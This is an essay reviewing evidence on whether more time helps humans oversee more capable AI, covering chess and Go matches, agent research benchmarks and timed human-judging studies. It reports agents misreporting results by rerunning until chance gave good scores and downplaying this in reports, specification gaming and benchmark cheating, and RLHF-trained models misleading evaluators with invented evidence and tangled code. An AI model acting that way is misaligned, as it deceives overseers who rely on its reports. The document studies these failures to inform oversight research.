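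In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by the chess program Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Most of Leela's wins came from deep complications that master-level players could usually see through if they had enough time. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman) explains how the program learns to create these complications. Its developers have a network play with a piece missing against another network that imitates people. Leela's search can then look for moves that humans tend to miss.

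Humans gain from extra time partly because of limitations in this design. At queen odds, Leela's search models an opponent who looks at only about 40 positions per move. With ten minutes, a strong player may see more than that, and a trap that would work in blitz is then just a bad move. Leela also doesn't adjust its play to how much time its opponent has left. A program that did could save complicated positions for when the human was short of time, and the human would then gain less from slightly more time.

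Players can also reduce how much they have to check. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess but eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter traded pieces until Leela had few possible moves left, then checked that each one was harmless. The winning attempt took about 40 minutes. The closest equivalent for an overseer would be to limit the actions available to an AI system before reviewing the ones it took.

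Some overseers have an advantage like the extra rook. If they can reject a suspicious code change without losing much, a harmful change gets through only if they miss something, and more time to review it should help. Other overseers lose a lot by rejecting good work, or must find the right answer without a safe fallback. Their position is more like a game with equal pieces, where avoiding mistakes may not be enough.

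### What it costs to halve one's own clock

Games between people also show the effect of changing only one player's time. In Lichess tournaments, players can halve their own clock before a game, which the site calls berserking. *Fair time handicaps*, a post on Lichess, analysed tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did this. These stronger players played as if their rating were 155 points lower in five-minute games, 168 lower in three-minute games and 293 lower in one-minute games. The table below compares these losses with the gains against Leela.

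| Human's total time | Setting | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 1 minute | Ordinary games | 293 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | Leela without a queen | about 300 |
| 1.5 to 3 minutes | Ordinary games | 168 |
| 2 to 4 minutes | Leela without a queen | about 150 |
| 2.5 to 5 minutes | Ordinary games | 155 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | Leela without a queen | about 150 |
| 5 minutes to 2 hours | Leela without a rook | about 105 to 130 on average |

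The estimates agree fairly well, and they show that extra time helps less as the clock gets longer. At the fastest speeds, some of the loss comes from the time it takes to move the pieces rather than from having less time to think. Blass notes that bullet players need to move the mouse quickly, and the post on time handicaps estimates that moving the pieces takes about 30 seconds more per game on a real board than online. The players who halved their clocks chose to do so and may have been unusually comfortable with fast chess, in which case the figures understate what an average player would lose.

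The post's author then tested the estimates with friends. To give a player rated 1969 an even chance against one rated 2217, the model left the weaker player with four minutes and cut the stronger player's time to 61 seconds, with two seconds added per move for both. In a 20-game tournament with such handicaps, the higher-rated players scored 10.5 points, almost exactly half, though 20 games are too few to confirm the model.

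### When thinking pays

Extra time also helps more when people spend it on the right moves. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied more than 12 million Lichess games. For each position, they used Stockfish to find the best move from a search 15 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately) and the best move from a search one move deep. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the estimated chance of winning between the two moves. In one position, taking a pawn with the queen looks best in a shallow search, but a deeper search shows that it allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate.

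Players spent longer on positions where deeper search helped more. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the benefit.

This study measured how people chose to use their time and did not vary how much they had, but it suggests a difficulty for oversight. People seem to learn with experience which positions need more thought. Chess players find out when they were wrong because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. An overseer who approves a subtly wrong medical answer may never find out, so practice may not teach overseers which answers to check more carefully. If overseers are also less capable than the AI system, they may spend most of their extra time on the wrong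 parts of its work.

### A grandmaster with thirty times as long

A match in June 2016 tested whether extra time could make up for a program's superior skill. Sergey Erenburg, a grandmaster with a FIDE rating of 2591, played four games against Komodo, then the world's top chess program. Erenburg had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Komodo had 3 minutes plus 1 second per move. Both sides started with all their pieces. Copeland, in *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match*, lists five other handicaps. Komodo ran on one processor core instead of its usual 24, could not think during Erenburg's turns, had almost no prepared openings, had no tables of solved endgames and always played Black. Even so, it won 3.5 to 0.5.

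Kaufman, who also worked on Komodo, did not expect Erenburg to win a game, but he predicted in *Next Komodo vs. GM handicap match* (Kaufman, 2016) that Erenburg would have little trouble getting draws. The last game shows how hard it was to get one. Erenburg held a solid position until move 39, then made one mistake that lost a pawn and the game. He could probably have survived it if he had started with an extra rook. With equal pieces, he could draw by playing carefully but could win only if Komodo made a mistake.

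A strong program needs very little time to avoid simple mistakes. In another match with equal pieces, the grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an earlier version of Leela. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* estimates that a quarter of a second of thought would have prevented one of Leela's blunders in that match.

How much a program gains from longer thinking depends on its design. In *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (Barbosa, 2025), a forum thread about a Leela network, one contributor puts the gain at about 42 points per doubling of thinking time for conventional programs and 90 to 120 for Leela, a rate the post compares to that of humans. For Leela, the gain can exceed 200 points when time is very short, or fall to 20 or 30 when most games end in draws. These are one person's rules of thumb, but they help explain the Komodo match.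 A thirtyfold difference in time is about 4.9 doublings. At 42 points per doubling, Komodo would have lost only about 200 points by having a thirtieth of Erenburg's time, while a human who gains 110 points per doubling would lose about 540.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much time Erenburg would have needed to draw level. By the Elo formula, Komodo's score of 3.5 out of 4 corresponds to a lead of about 340 points, though four games leave a wide margin of error. If Erenburg gained 110 points per doubling and Komodo kept its four minutes, he would have needed about 17 hours per game. If both clocks grew in proportion, his advantage per doubling would be only 68 points, and he would have needed about 63 hours while Komodo had two. Against a program that gained 100 points per doubling, his advantage would be 10 points, and he would have needed more than three million years per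 game.

Nobody has tested how much humans gain from extra time in games this long, and the gains would almost certainly level off. The calculation still shows that a higher return to time may not help in practice if the AI starts far enough ahead. An overseer's task is also easier than beating Komodo, and experiments in which a player takes advice from possibly deceptive advisers are closer to oversight.

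More thinking time doesn't always help an AI system whose success depends on human mistakes. A developer of the odds programs explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a longer search can find the correct reply to Leela's own traps, so the program stops setting them. The developers have changed the search to reduce this problem. After the increase to 30,000 positions a move in January 2025, Leela played about 500 games at knight odds without losing on the board, although Kaufman said the improvement might be a coincidence. Humans would probably have gained less from the slower games if Leela's thinking time had increased as much as theirs, but it isn't clear how much less.

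### Days per move in correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to consult chess programs, so each game is between two teams of human and machine. The American Jon Edwards became world champion in 2022 after winning only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew from the tournament. He drew all his other games.

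Edwards believes that people still contribute long-term planning. In one game, he took 38 moves to force his opponent to advance a pawn by one square. He said no computer would have considered the sequence, but the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. Other players say they decide which openings the program should examine more deeply, or compare several programs with different weaknesses.

Draws like these make it hard to measure what the human adds. Both sides have strong programs, and chess with few mistakes usually ends in a draw. A useful test would match an experienced correspondence player with a program against the same program running alone, with equal computing time. The titles show that someone with days to think and a strong program can avoid losing to a similar team, but without such a test we can't tell whether the person's days of thought affected the result.

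### Studying a Go program's weaknesses

The clearest human success against a superhuman program came from study before the game. In 2022, a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by building a position in which KataGo did not detect that a large ring of its own stones was in danger.

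Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it in early 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. More search time made KataGo less vulnerable to the attacking program but did not remove the weakness. When developers later trained KataGo to resist the attack, researchers found new attacks that worked.

A person probably would not have discovered this weakness by thinking for longer during a game. A computer found it by playing a huge number of games against a program that did not change, and Pelrine then had to learn what to look for. An overseer could benefit from the same kind of study, but only if they could test the AI system repeatedly in trials where its failures do no harm. They might have to start again whenever the developer releases a new version.

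## Humans and AI agents given the same task and the same hours

AI research is more like the work that overseers have to review than chess is. It is open-ended, it can take days, and AI companies already give much of it to agents. Researchers have therefore given human experts and AI agents the same research tasks and compared how fast each group improves as they get more time.

### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, developed RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended engineering tasks in machine learning (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. The tasks were therefore hard enough that extra time could make a difference.

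AI agents attempted the same tasks with several time budgets.

| Total hours per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agent |
| 32 | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The human score rose from a quarter of the agents' score at two hours to slightly above it at eight, and the two were probably equal near the eight-hour mark. Over that period, the ratio of the human score to the agents' score roughly doubled each time the hours doubled. From eight to 32 hours, it grew more slowly, by a factor of no more than about 1.4 per doubling.

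One likely reason is that a person has to read unfamiliar code and get a first experiment running before scoring any points, while an agent can read the code in minutes. If reviewing AI work requires similar preparation, extending a review from ten minutes to an hour could help an overseer much more than extending it from one day to six.

### How four attempts make 32 hours

Wijk and colleagues scored RE-Bench using best-of-$k$, which treats $k$ separate attempts as one and counts only the highest score. Each human attempt lasted eight hours, so 32 human hours means the best of four attempts rather than one 32-hour attempt. An agent could divide the same total into many shorter attempts.

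If a single attempt reaches some standard with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts reaches it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Experts matched the reference solution in 24% of their attempts. At that rate, the best of four attempts would match it 67% of the time, assuming all seven tasks are equally hard. The improvement comes from choosing among more people's attempts, not from anyone thinking longer. Someone who spent four working days on one task might learn from each failed idea and do better than the best of four newcomers, or might stay stuck on the first approach.

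Choosing the best attempt is easy in RE-Bench because most of its tasks have a score that agents can see as they work. An organisation that asks four reviewers whether a plan is safe has no such score, so if only one reviewer notices a flaw, that reviewer has to persuade the others.

### Whether benchmarks stop agents too early

Joel Becker, who helped build RE-Bench, argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026) that many tests understate what AI systems can do because the agents do too little work. Becker would let an agent keep using tokens until its performance stops rising or it has cost more than a person would for the same task.

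Some agents stop before their time runs out. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, to train a basic language model to do well on a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Becker thinks these models could have done better. The correlation doesn't prove this, because an agent may also work longer when it has found something that works.

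In other tests, people get more time than agents. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. As in RE-Bench, agents led early on, but people overtook them with more time. People with doctoral-level training in machine learning, counting the best of three attempts, scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. Becker accepts that giving people more time may have been reasonable in 2025, when the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours, but expects models from April 2026 to make good use of much more time.

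RE-Bench's developers had also expected agents to soon stop improving, because the models of the time seemed far too weak for the tasks. With more data, the developers found that scores kept rising with the number of attempts, although early results had appeared to level off slightly between 12 and 20. Progress within a single attempt usually did level off, but a simple program can run short attempts one after another and keep the best result.

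This is good evidence that agents had not reached a ceiling. But it doesn't remove the human lead at 32 hours, because Wijk and colleagues already let the agents use best-of-$k$. If scores follow a bell curve, each doubling of attempts also adds less than the one before: the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above a typical attempt, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of 16 1.77. A commenter on Becker's post likewise expects the gains per doubling to stay level at best, and probably to shrink. An agent that learned from its earlier attempts could do better.

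Becker adds that equal hours may be the wrong comparison. Agents would often look stronger if the comparison used the full cost of the work.

### The price of a 1% gain

In July 2026, METR researchers compared humans and AI agents by measuring expenditure horizons, the budgets at which human work catches up with an agent's. They included the cost of computing power for experiments in an agent's spending.

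Their task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

The researchers first estimated what it costs to have people cut training time by 1%. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took about 142 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Together, those records cut training time by 9.8%, or 1% for roughly every 14 hours of work. The researchers also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with human figures, so the researchers scaled its estimates up, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500.

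Agents running on six models then started from the 78th record, which took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so the researchers reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported disappeared, because these agents had only kept changes that got a lucky run. The other four models had made real progress, with expenditure horizons between about $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

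The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as the researchers showed by varying it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon grows by a factor of 120 between the first row and the last, though the agent's work is the same. An organisation can therefore learn little from a statement that people overtake AI "after $3,000" unless its own staff work at a similar price.

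The comparison also counts computing power in the agents' costs but leaves it out of the human estimate. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs because the agents had constant use of 32 chips. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all their records. METR's researchers expect a more efficient setup to make the agents' progress cheaper, but they doubt it would improve the final result much.

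### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent can outperform a person for $1,000, running it twice often doesn't give twice the gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones. A person is slower but can reach them all.

Let $\lambda$ be the share of apples that the agent can reach. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and let $r_H$ and $r_A$ be the rates at which each finds the apples that are left. The share of apples remaining on the tree is

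$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1 - \lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, where only human spending counts. In the following invented example, the agent can reach 40% of the apples and works ten times as fast as the human, with $r_A = 0.5$ and $r_H = 0.05$ per $1,000.

| Budget | Picked by human alone | Picked by agent alone | Picked by the best mix |
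|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| $4,000 | 18% | 35% | 35% |
| $8,000 | 33% | 39% | 47% |
| $16,000 | 55% | 40% | 64% |
| $32,000 | 80% | 40% | 84% |

The agent leads until about $10,100, when the human overtakes it. Doubling the agent's budget from $8,000 to $16,000 adds less than one percentage point. The best plan is to spend on the agent until another dollar would buy as much from the human, and then to switch. That happens at a spending level of

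$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda\,(r_A - r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H},$$

which is about $3,600 here. All further money goes to the human, who still has most of the tree left to pick.

The same reasoning may apply to checking. Once an AI reviewer has found every flaw it can recognise, a second pass by the same system would find little, and a human reviewer's time would be most useful for finding the flaws the AI cannot recognise. Cunningham and Shetty did not test this, and the argument holds only if the person can recognise those flaws. Their model assumes that people can reach the whole tree, which may not be true of someone overseeing a more capable system.

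Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as professionals could in between a week and a month. METR's later figure is smaller, a horizon of $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which pays for 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. One possible reason is that AI agents had already contributed to the NanoGPT record from which Opus 4.8 started, so some of the easiest improvements had already been made.

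The measured curves don't show whether agents' performance has a ceiling. In the NanoGPT runs, the newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, well into the thousands of dollars. Plotted against dollars on a linear scale, gains like these flatten out and look as though they are approaching a limit, even if there isn't one. If there is a ceiling, people eventually overtake the agent however much it spends, but otherwise the outcome depends on which side gains more per doubling. METR's researchers expect agents' returns to eventually stop falling off faster than people's, at which point the expenditure horizon will no longer be a meaningful measure.

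### Newer speedruns

Prime Intellect, an AI company, has since run a similar experiment with newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to other contestants' submissions, so this time the company gave the agents no internet access. It found that the models differed widely, including in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

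A post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, covers a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip as quickly as possible. Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the speedrun, but it also did the most specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in the rules of a task. Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of METR's NanoGPT task, so METR's researchers moved the timer and the final quality check into files that the agents could not edit.

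### Inventing a training method

Speedruns reward many small changes to an existing program. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could come up with something larger. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training language models. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper.

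On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, the method itself accounted for 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

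Best-of-$k$ scoring raises scores even when runs differ only by chance. If this random variation follows a bell curve, the best of 16 runs of a worthless method will score on average 1.77 standard deviations above the method's true performance. An agent with a larger budget can therefore produce a more convincing false result, and the overseer needs more time to expose it. Owen and Bye had to check all the results themselves.

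The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so a budget of thousands of dollars was not enough even for agents that had probably been trained on the answer. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a finished paper, not with people working under a time limit, so their test does not show at what time limit people and agents would perform equally well.

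### Work without a running score

Much professional work has no numeric score for an agent to optimize. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The one success was making basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test and partly automated it.

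In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An overseer could find the mistake in minutes by checking the settings, but might miss it even after spending an extra hour on the written conclusions.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a new round that November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

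### Whether the human lead at long budgets has lasted

RE-Bench's agents ran on models from 2024, which are now far out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's most recent figures, including an update of its "time horizon" measure. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

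METR rates each task by how long people take and then records whether the model succeeds. It doesn't compare people and models at a series of equal time limits, so a time horizon of a week doesn't mean that people overtake the model after a week. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

AI models tend to do less well when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an earlier METR finding that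 agents performed substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring.

Faisal also cites a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about their own use of AI. Naam estimates that models can handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with a success rate of 80%. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is so large that the kind of task seems to matter more than its length.

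People therefore seem to keep an advantage mainly on tasks where progress cannot be scored automatically, and a task's length alone no longer favours them. Even this advantage has exceptions, since an AI system has found a weakness in a cryptographic scheme that had survived two years of human review. None of these newer tests compared experts and current models on the same tasks at several time budgets, as RE-Bench did, so the budget at which experts now overtake models is unknown.

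### Doing a task and judging the result

These experiments measure how well people and agents do a task, whereas an overseer judges finished work, which can take much less time. In the NanoGPT study, a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster. Checking whether a claimed gain is real takes 40 runs of 86 seconds each, which add up to less than an hour, nearly all of it computer time.

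Those 40 runs don't show whether the change is worth keeping. METR asked the maintainer of the speedrun's code to review the work of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas, which accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes did save time, but only because the agent had fitted them so closely to the contest's target that they would probably fail elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once the model had almost reached the required standard. Someone who knew the code could see this weakness, which more runs of the same program would not have exposed.

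Doing a task can also prepare a person to judge other solutions to it. A RE-Bench expert who matched the agents after nearly eight hours had spent that time learning the problem. An overseer who receives an agent's finished solution after two hours hasn't started learning the problem, and might need anywhere from a few minutes to most of a day to find an error. METR's researchers recorded the maintainer's verdicts but did not test whether a shorter or longer review would have changed them.

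## People judging AI answers against the clock

In some experiments, participants act as overseers and have a few seconds or minutes to judge an AI system's answer. A longer limit would help them more if they lack time than if they lack knowledge.

### Missing time and missing knowledge

The clearest case of people who lack only time comes from *QuALITY* (2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. People first answered with only 45 seconds of access to the text. Most of them chose a wrong answer on 49.9% of the questions, which *QuALITY* labels "hard". Three new readers then answered a sample of the questions with no time limit. Their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the rest.

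A majority vote overstates how accurate individual readers are. If three readers were each right about 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 89% of the time. The developers also dropped 12% of the original questions, either because readers without a time limit could not agree on an answer or because most of them found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. Almost all the remaining questions can therefore be settled with enough reading time.

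David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a 2023 set of four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes on each question with full web access and got 34% right, while experts in the relevant field got 65%.

Because guessing alone scores 25% on four-choice questions, 34% is even lower than it looks. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random among $m$ options. If the resulting score is $x$, then

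$$k = \frac{m x - 1}{m - 1}.$$

The table applies this formula to both sets of questions. The five-minute score comes from the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

| People and conditions | Score | Share known, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, one reader with 5 minutes | 48.6% | 31% |
| QuALITY, vote of three readers with no limit | 93.5% | 91% |
| GPQA, skilled non-experts with over 30 minutes and the web | 34% | 12% |
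| GPQA, experts in the field | 65% | 53% |

The GPQA non-experts had at least 40 times as long as the people who saw a QuALITY text for 45 seconds, but they did little better than guessing. A story contains the answer, so more reading time helps the reader find it. A question in quantum chemistry may depend on a concept that depends on several others, and a newcomer may not know what to search for or whether a page applies to the problem. Another half hour would probably change little, though a year of study might change a lot.

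### AI help in place of reading time

Bowman and colleagues kept their five-minute limit fixed and tested whether an AI assistant could make up for it. Participants could chat with a language model that had been given the whole story. On its own, the model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, or 66.9% when it generated 20 chains of reasoning and the researchers used an automatic score to select the best. With the model's help, participants answered 76.8% correctly.

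With five minutes to read, the participants' combined vote was right 50.0% of the time without AI and 86.0% with it, compared with 93.5% for readers who had no time limit. The assistant therefore closed about five sixths of the gap between five minutes and unlimited time. This estimate is rough because it compares different readers and different questions, and only four people took part in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant, who scored 89% without help and seems to have been an exceptionally fast reader.

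Participants found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation and then search the story for it. Checking a quotation takes seconds, while finding the right passage without one might take many minutes. The method worked less well on questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was, because the model more often made things up and there was no single passage to check.

The time limit also changed how people questioned the model. In a second part of the experiment, other participants answered questions from a test called MMLU with no timer. They averaged 10.9 turns per conversation and restarted it twice, often to see whether the model would give the same answer again. People who had five minutes for a story question averaged 6.3 turns and almost never restarted. A short limit may therefore give people enough time to look things up but not to cross-examine the model.

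It isn't clear that the longer conversations helped. On the exam questions, people scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, whose own best score was 65.6%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found that people were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange. People probably talked longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that talking did harm. But the finding fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. That strategy beats both the person and the model as long as each knows things the other doesn't. It would no longer beat a model that knows everything the person knows.

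Unlike most overseers, Bowman and colleagues' participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked.

### Models trained to win approval

Human judgments also shape AI systems, because developers train language models to produce answers that people approve of. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model earns a reward for answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how well people with limited time can judge a model after such training.

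"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" trained small language models to answer reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset and to solve programming problems from the APPS dataset. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a story was right, and could see the story and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

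The training raised the share of the models' answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The table gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
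| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The largest increases were 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had put in less effort after the training. For story questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after. For programs, they spent slightly longer after the training, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Shorter reviews therefore don't explain the increase. But the evaluators worked close to the time limit throughout, and Wen and colleagues did not test a longer limit, so nobody knows how much of the increase another ten minutes would have removed.

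More time would probably help evaluators more with the stories than with the programs. After training, the model supported wrong answers about the stories with invented evidence and selective quotations, which a person who had read the whole text could often recognise. Evaluators typically checked the programs with a few simple tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, so wrong programs often passed everything the evaluators tried. The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. An evaluator who spent an extra half hour writing more simple tests might only become more confident in a broken program.

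Removing the time limit from the ratings used in training may not be enough either. In the first row of the table, the reward came from a program that imitated people who had rated answers without a time limit, and false positives still rose by 24.1 points. The program imitated them imperfectly, and a model can learn to exploit both the program's mistakes and the raters' mistakes.

### A few more seconds to disagree

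When people see an answer before thinking about a question, they tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Adjusting takes effort, so people with more time might move further from a wrong answer. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by varying how long people had to consider an AI's prediction.

The study's 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 examples and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 students while seeing the AI's prediction, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. Every participant worked with all four time allowances, in random order, and could not move on early. The experimenters reversed the AI's prediction for eight students whose results it had predicted correctly,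 to see whether participants would notice an error they knew enough to catch.

People rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25, an increase of about 14 percentage points per doubling of time. The estimate is imprecise because each figure comes from 94 decisions. A line fitted to all four time limits rises by 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

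The other 28 predictions were the AI's own. People disagreed with only about 10% of them at every time limit, although a quarter were wrong. Extra seconds therefore helped people notice errors that contradicted what they had learned in practice, but seem to have done little to help them notice the AI's own errors. Presumably the facts about the student were misleading in those cases, and would still mislead a person who looked at them for longer.

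### When relying less on the AI helps

An overseer who disagrees with an AI more often doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $a$. Let $r$ be the probability that the person accepts its answer when it is right, and $w$ the probability that the person accepts it when it is wrong. The person's own accuracy, as Rastogi and colleagues show, is then

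$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

The first term covers right answers that the person accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that the person rejects. Now suppose extra time lowers $r$ by $d_r$ and $w$ by $d_w$. Accuracy rises only if

$$\frac{d_w}{d_r} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

| AI accuracy | How much more acceptance of wrong answers must fall than acceptance of right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 time as much |
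| 60% | More than 1.5 times |
| 75% | More than 3 times |
| 90% | More than 9 times |
| 99% | More than 99 times |

If extra time makes people equally more sceptical of right and wrong answers, $d_w$ and $d_r$ are equal, and the extra time helps only when the AI is wrong more than half of the time. With a better AI, extra time helps only if people become much more selective about which answers they reject.

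In an invented example, a longer review cuts the share of wrong answers that a person accepts from 60% to 40%, and the share of right answers they accept from 98% to 95%. If the AI is 75% accurate, the person's accuracy in judging its answers rises from 83.5% to about 86%. If the AI is 90% accurate, the person's accuracy falls from 92.2% to 91.5%, even though they catch 50% more errors.

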